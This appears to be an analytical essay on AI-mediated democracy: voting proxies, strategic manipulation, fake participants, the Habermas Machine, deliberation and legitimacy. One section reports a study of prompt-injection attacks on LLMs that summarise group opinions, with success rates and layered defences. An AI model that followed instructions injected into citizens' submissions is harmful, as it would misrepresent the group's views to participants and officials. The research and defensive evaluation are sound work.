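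With five options, a program can find a voter's best ballot by trying all 120 rankings. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program to provide the correct answers for a test of LLMs. The test covers 600 small elections under five voting rules, and also checks whether a model misreports its preferences when doing so can't help. The paper gives no results for any model, but a proxy could run such a program instead of relying on an LLM to work out the best ballot.

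Limited information may protect elections from manipulation better than limited computing power does. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) treats the two as separate obstacles. Citizen 3 had to know how the others would vote, whereas a voter in a national election has only polls to go by. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100,000 small neural networks that had limited information about other voters. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily, but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. A company that hosted proxies for much of the electorate would have far better information, because it could predict most of the ballots.

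### Lying to one's own proxy

Even if a proxy works out the best ballot for a citizen, she can still have reason to lie to it about what she wants. Gibbard's broader result also applies to voting through proxies, since this is just a more complicated procedure for turning what people say into a decision.

Suppose three councillors each have one vote on whether to build a clinic, buy a minibus for trips to the regional hospital, or do nothing. If there is a tie, nothing changes. Councillor 1 prefers the clinic, then the minibus, then doing nothing. Councillor 2 prefers the minibus, then the clinic, then doing nothing. Councillor 3 wants to do nothing. If the first two vote for their favourites, the three-way tie means they get neither, so one of their proxies has to vote for the other councillor's favourite.

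If councillor 1's proxy would give way and vote for the minibus, she can falsely tell it that she would rather have nothing than the minibus. Her proxy then has no reason to vote for the minibus, and if councillor 2's proxy can predict this, it will vote for the clinic. If councillor 2's proxy would have given way from the start, he has the same reason to lie to his proxy. Lying works only if the proxies can predict each other, but software designed to vote strategically would try to do that.

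Proxies could still spare people most of the calculation. If everyone had equally good proxies, skill at playing the system would matter less than it does among human voters, but if the best proxies cost money, the people who bought them would have an advantage. The system would also collect the proxies' strategic ballots, not the honest preferences people had given them, so officials couldn't treat the ballots as a record of what citizens want.

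### Organised groups and invented participants

Parties, unions and churches already legitimately advise their members how to vote. The secret ballot limits their power, because a member can promise to follow the advice and then vote as she likes. An AI proxy that records its votes could remove this protection. An employer or a vote buyer could demand to see the record, or insist on setting up the proxy himself.

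Fake participants are a greater danger in online consultations than in elections, because consultations often have no equivalent of an electoral register. A slate of statements chosen to represent participants proportionally would represent a large group of fakes too. If 100 real people share five statements, an attacker who adds 25 fake participants controls a fifth of the total, enough to claim one of the five. Fake accounts also give an advantage in quadratic voting, where casting ten votes from one account takes 100 credits, but casting one vote from each of ten accounts takes 10 in total.

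Organisers could once spot some campaigns because many submissions had the same wording, but an LLM can give every fake participant their own biography, opinions and style. Detecting generated text wouldn't solve this, because many genuine citizens also use AI to help them write, and an AI interviewer may draft the summary of their views.

Checking identities is more reliable than judging the text. The system could accept only people on the electoral register, or invite a random sample of them by post. Random invitations also make it harder for an organised group to flood the consultation, but they exclude everyone who isn't invited. Strict identity checks create a privacy risk if a database links names to detailed political views. To reduce that risk, one organisation could check identities and issue anonymous codes while another collects the opinions, much as some postal votes use two envelopes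 to separate the voter's name from the ballot.

### Hostile text in consensus systems

Somebody can steer an LLM that collects citizens' opinions through prompt injection, which means submitting text that causes the model to depart from its task. This works because the model receives both opinions and instructions as text and may mistake one for the other. A ballot-counting machine reads only the marked choices, so nothing a voter writes in the margin can change how it counts the other ballots. Blocking access to the system can't prevent prompt injection, because citizens have to be able to submit text.

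Gudiño-Rosero tested how this affects models that write a consensus statement for a group. He used opinions on 62 policy questions from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed issues such as whether to raise the minimum wage. He replaced one person's opinion with a hostile text and asked seven fairly small LLMs to write the group's statement. Another model classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. He counted only cases in which the LLM's statement had matched the majority view before the attack, which left about 35,500 comparisons.

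| Statement before the attack | Changed to agreement when the attack favoured the proposal | Changed to disagreement when the attack opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Disagreed | 58% | not applicable |
| Agreed | not applicable | 35.3% |

Groups with finely balanced opinions were the most vulnerable in every model. This is partly unsurprising, because a single honest supporter could also tip an evenly split group of five. The 58% is more worrying, since replacing one opinion shouldn't reverse the result unless the majority was very small. Texts that gave the model orders or insisted that agreement was impossible did more damage than emotional appeals or invented statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks matching the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those matching the positions of left-wing pro-independence parties.

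Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences, one after another, to one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B. A detector removed suspicious submissions. Another program reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, so that the model never saw the original wording. Finally, he trained the model to count the positions before writing its statement.

| Defences | Statements whose position was wrong |
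|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the hostile texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet it removed less than a fifth of the errors. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably came from the model's failure to follow the majority of the genuine opinions. Training the model to count helped most. Giving an untrained model a calculator was less effective and left an error rate of 29.6%. Even when there was no attack, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements.

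These figures may not apply to larger models or larger groups. In a city-wide consultation, one hostile text would be a tiny share of the submissions, but if the model follows it as an instruction, its effect doesn't depend on that share. Gudiño-Rosero tested only attacks that a person could read and understand, and he warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it. Participants can provide another safeguard by voting on the finished statement, as they did in the British experiment. They would probably notice if the statement contradicted most of their views, but might miss a subtle change to it if the group was already divided.

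### Control by the operator

An operator can influence the results without altering anyone's answers, by choosing the model and writing its instructions. Even an operator that tries to be neutral may still influence them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs that were told to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

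A model's answers when asked directly for its opinions were only a rough guide to these shifts, with a correlation of 0.41. The models' answers about atheism were favourable, but their rewrites still shifted other people's posts against it. A government that checked a model's answers before buying it could therefore miss a bias in how it rewrites what citizens say.

Small shifts can add up when people read one another's AI-edited opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having each person repeatedly combine her initial opinion with the edited opinions of others. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives 20% weight to her initial opinion and 80% to other people's edited opinions. If the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 100, the first edit turns 50 into 55, and people's unedited opinions eventually settle at about 64. The result depends on these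 weights, and real people may discount text that they know an AI has edited.

A single instruction can also introduce bias. The social network X has a feature that asks its model, Grok, to explain a post. When Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok posts about abortion, it supplied supporting context more often for posts that opposed abortion than for posts that defended abortion rights. They were able to trace the difference to one guideline that X had given the model because X had published how the feature works. This is a good reason to require public systems to publish their instructions.

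A dishonest operator could also, for example, leave out a popular compromise, remind only one side's supporters to check their proxies, or make it easier for some people to register. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, found that some voting methods resist control by the people who run them because the necessary calculations are too difficult, while others are vulnerable. As with bundling and agenda-setting, detailed records of everyone's preferences would make such control easier.

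Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, compare the outside organisations that run public deliberations with the vendors of election systems. They warn that making a process binding before it can withstand adversaries risks committing an organisation to a bad decision. Gudiño-Rosero recommends open-source models under state control. This would reduce dependence on private companies, but it would also give the government in power control over a system that measures whether citizens support its policies.

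An independent body could check the operator by asking a random sample of citizens the same questions. If the system reported 56% support for a hospital tax and a sample of 1,000 showed 49%, something would probably be wrong. Detecting a shift of one or two points would take a much larger sample.

### How AI exposes existing ballots

Elections and ballot questions also have operators, vendors and organised groups, and AI may worsen some of their weaknesses. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, is most concerned about citizens' initiatives, in which people who collect enough signatures can force a public vote. AI can draft the law, find people likely to sign, direct volunteers to them and tailor the campaign to each voter. Altman sees initiatives as a safety valve for public discontent, but fears that AI will make them so cheap and frequent that they destabilise politics.

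A signature requirement tests whether a proposal has supporters and whether they care enough to organise. If AI does most of the organising, the same number of signatures is weaker evidence of public demand. More proposals would also reach the ballot, where voters already struggle to give each one much attention.

Altman describes an imaginary European country in 2029, where AI drafts an initiative for mass deportations and organises the signature drive within days. Fake citizens then campaign for it online, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Because the scenario is invented, it is not evidence that such a campaign would succeed. Altman also mentions real cases, including a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging that circulated shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, but says only that it may have affected the result. He proposes watermarks for AI-generated content, publicly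 run AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms.

AI can be used to create fake campaigners and persuasive messages whether people vote on paper or through an AI-based system. With an AI-based system, an attacker could also interfere with how the software records, predicts or combines people's views. Changing 50,000 paper votes would require persuading 50,000 people or tampering with ballots at many polling stations, where rival parties can watch the count. But if a million AI proxies that vote for people shared the same software, an attacker might be able to change all their votes by altering one instruction.

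Ballots are more vulnerable than an AI-based system to manipulation by whoever writes the question. The health minister who proposed a 1.9 per cent tax rise could succeed because voters had no way to ask for one per cent. An AI system that drafted several options from citizens' own views would make that harder, even if people then chose among them on paper. Exaggeration or hostile text could still affect which options appeared, but not how voters marked their ballots.

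## Whether AI collection replaces public deliberation or supports it

Even an AI system that resisted every kind of manipulation could record the hospital voter's views without exposing them to anyone who disagrees. At a public meeting, a neighbour might object to her condition that the law reserve the new tax for hospitals, because the government then couldn't spend the money on schools if they needed it more. She would have to defend her condition, change it or drop it, and the neighbour might hear for the first time how long she had waited for her operation.

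*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes the aim of such an exchange as a decision that the group can justify to the people bound by it. Participants can also challenge the question itself. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* contrasts this with collecting people's perspectives inside a frame that the organisers have already chosen. If residents at the meeting concluded that the long waits came from a shortage of nurses, they could discuss nurses' pay instead of the tax. Hundreds of people might make the same point to an AI interviewer, but none of them would know that the others had made it.

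### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, argues that democracies struggle to achieve three goals together: political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), participation by as many people as possible, and deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses familiar methods to illustrate the conflict among these goals.

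| Method | Equality | Participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election or ballot question | yes | yes | little |
| Open online forum | no, because organised or confident people dominate | yes | some |
| Deliberative poll of a random sample | yes | no | yes |

Much of the conflict comes from a shortage of time. If 50,000 residents of a town each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last almost 35 days without a break. Dividing them into groups of ten would solve that problem, but each resident would hear only nine others, and somebody would have to combine the results of 5,000 discussions.

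An LLM can read thousands of contributions in minutes, so it might let far more people take part in public deliberation. But deliberation also requires people to consider one another's reasons, and a model can't do that for them.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt to use AI this way is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind to act as a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a statement to the whole group. It works in six steps:

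1. Each of about five participants privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words.
2. An LLM reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging from what she wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
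5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The Schulze method uses head-to-head comparisons and can deal with majority cycles. Suppose nine people's rankings of three statements produce these results:

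| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 7 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 6 to 3 |
| C against A | C wins 5 to 4 |

The method compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. A beats B with 7 votes and B beats C with 6, so A's chain to C has a strength of 6. C's victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, so A wins. Near-copies of a statement don't split its support under this rule, which is useful because an LLM may write several similar drafts.

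Kahng and colleagues proved that rules of this type do not protect against random errors in predicted rankings. The participants' own votes limit the damage here, but participants can vote only for statements that ranked high enough in the predictions to be shown to them.

### What the experiments found

In total, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' 44%.

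The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', but people still agreed with the machine's statements more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

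The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine wrote some of the statements without them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

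Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is about the same as one person doing so in every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

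In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their level of agreement didn't change. This suggests the mediated process did more than expose people to other views. But these participants couldn't question one another or reply, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the winning statement, which suggests any good mediator might have had the same effect.

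To measure how much weight the machine gave minority opinions, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers and placed each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of a question. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the initial statements gave its position about that much weight. After the critiques, its weight rose to about 36%. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A statement's position on the line also can't show whether it includes the minority's best argument.

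Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Every group discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

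If opinions shifted in the same direction across groups, that could mean that people had found the better argument or that the machine had nudged them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how many of its members moved to that side. This is somewhat reassuring, but a statement with a balanced overall position can still persuade people through its choice of arguments.

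### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. According to Zaghouani's summary of Volpe's argument, Habermas saw consensus as something that serious discussion presupposes, not as the goal of deliberation. On this reading, people must already accept some common ground, such as a willingness to give reasons, but they needn't end up agreeing.

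The machine's designers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. A group can endorse a statement that its members agree on one point and disagree on another, which can help them decide what to discuss or vote on next. People may also accept a statement as the fair result of a process without sharing every view in it.

That answers part of the objection, but the machine still selects statements by their predicted endorsement. Nearly everyone would endorse "We want shorter hospital waits", which leaves open who should pay. It would be more useful to report that six people in ten would accept a higher tax and four would not, but the machine would select that statement only if its predicted endorsement were higher. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

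Anthis and colleagues ran into a similar problem with AI agents that negotiated on behalf of simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the negotiators agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. They seriously disagreed only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but the budget task also kept the negotiators from supporting everything at once, because a fixed budget can't give every priority more money.

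According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Habermas rejected the use of his name, saying that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using the name for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. In *Reason and Communication*, an essay on the legacy of Habermas, who died in 2026, Fuchs describes the public sphere he imagined as a place where communicative reason (roughly, people trying to understand one another) confronts instrumental reason (people treating one another as means to a goal). Software that searches for the wording most likely to win approval looks closer to the instrumental kind. Habermas's rejection is relevant to whether the tool fits his theory, but a tool that doesn't fit it could still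 help a group draft a statement.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also objects that deliberative approaches tend to assume away the competition for power between organised factions. A nurses' union and a taxpayers' association would campaign over the hospital tax, and whichever lost would keep campaigning after the group had approved its statement. The designers leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

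### Participants who never speak to one another

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with a machine. He doesn't think this counts as deliberation. Disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. The experiments also did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

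Tessler and colleagues accept that the format gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, but they argue that it also lets participants be frank without worrying about what others think, and stops anyone from dominating by talking the most. They add that a face-to-face meeting may benefit the 100 people who attend, but a decision based on it could affect a million others, who might gain more from a process that included them.

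Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the discussion is for. A committee that needs an acceptable text can probably do without much personal contact, but two groups of residents who have to share a hospital site for the next twenty years may need to trust each other for any agreement to last.

### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

Participants may also endorse a statement because they think a machine is objective, a possibility the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, the two suspect that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of the designers' choices, such as how to rank statements and how to tune the system. A different voting rule could produce a different statement from the same opinions.

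The designers worry about the opposite reaction, that people will distrust a result because an algorithm produced it. Researchers could test for both reactions by showing people the same statements, randomly labeled as written by a human or an AI. If the label changed how many people endorsed a statement, its support would depend partly on who they thought wrote it.

An experiment on live discussions shows why approval alone is weak evidence. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. In the larger of two studies, each group held some discussions with an LLM facilitator and one without.

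The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. Their most common reason was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion". The facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, an effect that an official would have missed by looking only at participants' satisfaction. The study used very short chats between strangers, so the results may not apply to a citizens' assembly.

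### Scaling up a mediator

Tessler and colleagues list other limits of the Habermas Machine. It doesn't check facts or keep people on topic, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. It relies on people writing what they really think, and hostile text can distort the output of models that do similar work. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing themselves. The designers intend its statements as something for people to discuss and amend, not as binding policy.

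The experiments also involved groups of about five, which a human mediator can manage. For 1,000 residents, the designers suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at each level, which would be easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

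Combining groups in stages can distort the result, however. If each stage passes on only the majority's view, a view could win with the support of six of the ten people at a table, at six of the ten tables in a cluster, in six of the ten clusters. That is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000. A minority of 40%, spread evenly, would lose at every table and disappear after the first stage. The machine's compromises would reduce this distortion, but nobody has yet shown by how much. Organisers could lower the risk by passing on a slate of statements from each table, as in generative social choice, instead of a single one.

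### Agents that deliberate for absent citizens

AI mediators still need people to write opinions and critiques on each question. Anthis and colleagues tested "pluralistic agents," which instead interview people once and then argue on their behalf. In their experiment on an AI safety budget, people liked these agents better than a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most preferred to take part themselves.

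The researchers scored the agents on a scale where the single AI is 0 and direct participation is 100. The agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. The difference in fairness between the agents and direct participation was small enough to be due to chance. The satisfaction score depends on the measure used: the 68 comes from a questionnaire people filled in after each process. By the same calculation, the agents would score about 58 when people compared all three processes at the end, and 40 when they rated their satisfaction during the discussions.

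The researchers asked participants to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, although nobody in the experiment had taken part in one, and opinion was evenly split. Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but this explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. Some comments suggest other reasons. One person felt "no agency in the discussion", and another thought that their agent had let others steamroll it.

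The agents' instructions also affected whose preferences prevailed. In 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people, the researchers randomly varied each person's instructions to her agent and compared the final budget with the one she had wanted. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no detectable difference.

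Long-winded and stubborn people can get their way in human meetings too, but a citizen who has never negotiated needs only seconds to copy an instruction telling their agent to be stubborn. If everyone does this, the agents may stop compromising. Plainly stating the desired figures worked better than exaggerating them, which is somewhat encouraging, but 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone might manipulate such a system.

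A citizen who sends an agent also has less chance to change her mind. People's preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct participation and 13.9 after the agents' discussion. The difference is small, and part of each change may be ordinary inconsistency, because nobody filled in the budget twice without either process in between. People in this experiment still paid attention to the topic and completed a survey before and after. A citizen whose agent joined hundreds of debates while she was at work would probably learn much less from them.

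### Reflection before a discussion

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

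All participants read a short neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text, with no AI taking part.

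The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures things such as how well people justify their positions, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they look for agreement. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. A difference of that size means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected on their own, which did no better than the video groups.

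The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. People who had reflected alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video, perhaps because they mostly rehearsed their own arguments. The AI may have helped by asking participants to consider the other side and following up on their answers.

During the seven minutes, 30% of people talking to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those watching the video. But by the end of the group discussion, the average change was almost the same in all conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and its direction didn't differ either. The AI therefore seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway, as an AI should if it is meant to prepare people without pushing them towards a conclusion.

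The scoring is a weak point because the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, guided the reflection and judged the discussions. It might have given higher scores to the kind of language its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large error less likely. The experiment also gave AI reflection to every member of a group or to none, whereas at a real meeting only some people would have prepared.

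Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose another way to judge whether an AI influences people acceptably, by comparing its effects with how opinions change in deliberative polls. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six LLMs and found that the models influenced them substantially. It counts in a model's favour if it moves people in the same direction as a balanced discussion does, but this isn't enough, because someone who merely trusted the model can reach the same conclusion as someone who weighed the objections.

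AI can also manage the discussion itself. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections in six middle-income countries. Groups of eight to ten people talked by video on a Stanford University platform whose software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and stepped in if someone was uncivil. It also helped each group choose questions for a panel of experts. This control over who spoke and when is a form of power, but people still heard and answered one another's arguments.

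### Who would accept the invitation

Most of these experiments recruited people who had signed up to do online studies, so they are weak evidence of who would come to a public event run by AI. A survey of 1,850 people, representative of the German population, provides better evidence. Researchers described the same deliberative tasks to them, with either AI or human facilitators. People were less willing to take part if AI ran the discussion, and expected the discussion to be worse. The gap was smaller among those who thought AI benefits society or who tended to see it as humanlike.

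These were reactions to a description, and people may change their minds once they try it. Participants liked the AI facilitators in the charity experiment, and Tessler and colleagues cite research in which people rated discussions on the Stanford platform about as highly as those with human moderators. But people who decline an invitation don't get to try it. Suppose half of all citizens distrust AI, and 10% of them accept an invitation, compared with 20% of everyone else. People who distrust AI would then make up only a third of the participants, which would seriously bias an assembly on how the government should use AI.

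Organisers could offer human facilitators to anyone who prefers them, though this would cost more and the groups led by humans might not be comparable with those led by AI. They could also recruit a random sample and keep inviting people until the participants' attitudes to AI matched those of the public.

### Which designs displace argument

Whether an AI system for collecting preferences replaces public deliberation depends mainly on whether citizens can hear and answer each other's reasons, and whether they can revise their views before anyone uses them.

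| Design | Do citizens answer one another? | Effect on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that votes unasked | no | displaces it |
| Agents that debate for absent citizens | no, the agents do | displaces it |
| Habermas Machine used alone | only by criticising a shared statement | mostly displaces it |
| Group statement or slate discussed at a later meeting | yes | prepares it |
| AI-guided reflection before a meeting | yes | prepares it |
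| Software that manages speaking turns | yes | supports it |

The Habermas Machine can support public deliberation or replace it, depending on what happens after it produces a group's statement. If the group meets to discuss the statement, its members already know where they agree. If officials take the statement and cancel the meeting, they have replaced an argument among citizens with several private conversations. Similarly, the hospital voter could use the record of her interview to explain at a meeting why she wants the money reserved, or officials could use it as a reason not to hold a meeting.

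AI collection can displace public deliberation only where deliberation would otherwise have happened. Most citizens never attend an assembly, so a government that replaces a tick-box survey with the Habermas Machine gives them more chance to respond to other people's views. AI agents could likewise represent people on technical questions that no public meeting would discuss. The risk of displacement is greater where meetings, party branches or citizens' assemblies already exist, because a cheaper substitute gives officials a reason to cut them.

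The designs that best preserve argument among citizens don't solve Fishkin's trilemma. Seven minutes of reflection can improve a discussion, but people still need time to hold it. The deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections took about ten hours per person over two days. Software can moderate thousands of such groups at once, which removes the shortage of facilitators, but citizens would still need about ten free hours for every bill. A proxy could save them that time only if they took no part in the discussion.

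## Whether the result would have the authority of a vote

A voter might lose a vote on a hospital tax and still think she ought to pay it. A decision is legitimate if the people who lost have a duty to accept it anyway. A good decision can lack legitimacy. If a retired judge wrote a better tax law than parliament's and posted it online, nobody would have to obey it.

A supporter of AI collection could argue for its legitimacy like this:

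1. A political decision is legitimate so far as it reflects what citizens want.
2. An AI system can reflect what citizens want more accurately than ballots do.
3. Decisions that follow the AI system's output therefore have at least as good a claim to acceptance as decisions that follow ballots.

The argument starts from what political theorists call aggregative democracy. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman says its goal is to measure people's preferences accurately, combine them fairly and satisfy them. His example is Jamie Susskind's imagined "data democracy", in which a central system works out what citizens want from their travel, purchases, searches and metabolic rates. Susskind would use the results to inform politicians. But Lechterman points out that if politicians exist only to process preferences, a computer might do it more reliably. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes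 a binding version, in which every citizen has an AI agent that votes on every bill according to its owner's preferences.

Lechterman objects that late-night shopping and scrolling may reveal people's vices better than their values, and that some people want to dominate or abuse others. Even if a system accurately reported that most citizens want to bar a religious minority from public hospitals, the resulting law would be unjust. Ballots can also produce unjust laws, which is one reason many democracies let courts strike laws down.

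Elections also show that authority doesn't come from accuracy alone. In Florida in 2000, the layout of the ballot in Palm Beach County confused voters, and political scientists later estimated that more than 2,000 of Al Gore's supporters had voted for Pat Buchanan by mistake. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. A system that accurately measured those voters' preferences would probably have shown Gore winning Florida, but officials had to count the votes as cast. Many of Gore's supporters thought the mistakes tainted the result, so authority evidently also depends on reflecting what people want.

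### A machine that predicts every vote

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a computer called Multivac chooses one American as the voter of the year and questions him. It infers everyone else's opinions from his answers and names the winner of every elected office, without anyone casting a vote. Some companies sell "AI polls", in which LLMs stand in for human respondents, and the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris sees this as a step in Multivac's direction. Revel and Pénigaud also mention Multivac, and ask why a sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace majority voting, which itself gives an imperfect picture of what people want.

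Multivac might make mistakes, so a stricter test is to imagine a machine that correctly predicts how every citizen would vote next Sunday, including who would stay at home and who would spoil their ballot. If legitimacy depends only on reflecting what citizens want, the government would be entitled to cancel the election and swear in the predicted winner.

Someone who holds a procedural view of legitimacy would disagree, because a vote is an act as well as a piece of information. If a friend knows for certain that the hospital voter would sign a petition and signs her name without asking, he has forged her signature, even though he got her opinion right. On this view, elections have authority because they give all citizens equal power and each citizen uses it herself. She can withhold her vote, change her mind in the polling booth, and answer to her neighbours for what she did. If the machine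 votes for her, she has not used her power.

Replacing an election with the machine would shift control from voters to whoever runs the machine, even if, as its defenders could argue, the result would be the same because it already accounts for abstentions and last-minute changes of mind. A president who is certain to win an election still has to face people who could remove him, but if he cancels it, he has to worry only about the machine's operators.

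Others reply that only results matter. Lechterman calls them instrumentalists. They value democracy because it tends to protect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and make countries prosperous. To test their view, he imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything ever digitised and rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. If it reliably governed better than people do, a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral duty to hand over power.

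Lechterman doubts that an appeal to equality justifies rejecting the algocrat either. Giving some people more power than others suggests that they are wiser or worthier, but the algocrat isn't a member of society and wouldn't demand privileges from anyone. The remaining objection is that people would feel alienated from laws they had not made themselves. He admits it is unclear how much this should count, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

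Instrumentalists have far less to gain from the perfect predictor than from the algocrat, because the predictor would choose the same government as the election. It would save only the cost and trouble of voting. Citizens would lose the campaign, which helps them form opinions, and the losing side could no longer watch the count.

Nobody could know that the machine was perfect without holding elections. Because ballots are secret, officials could compare only its totals with the real ones. A machine that predicted the wrong winner one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 elections in a row right. Once elections stopped, there would be no new results to check the machine against, and it would have to predict how people would vote after a campaign that never took place.

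The instrumentalist has a better case where citizens wouldn't have voted anyway. Citizens don't vote on most bills, and as Matsusaka found, legislators often go against the majority in their districts. Predicting citizens' views on such bills doesn't take a vote away from anyone, but it competes with the judgement of representatives, who were at least elected.

### Whether the people have a will to measure

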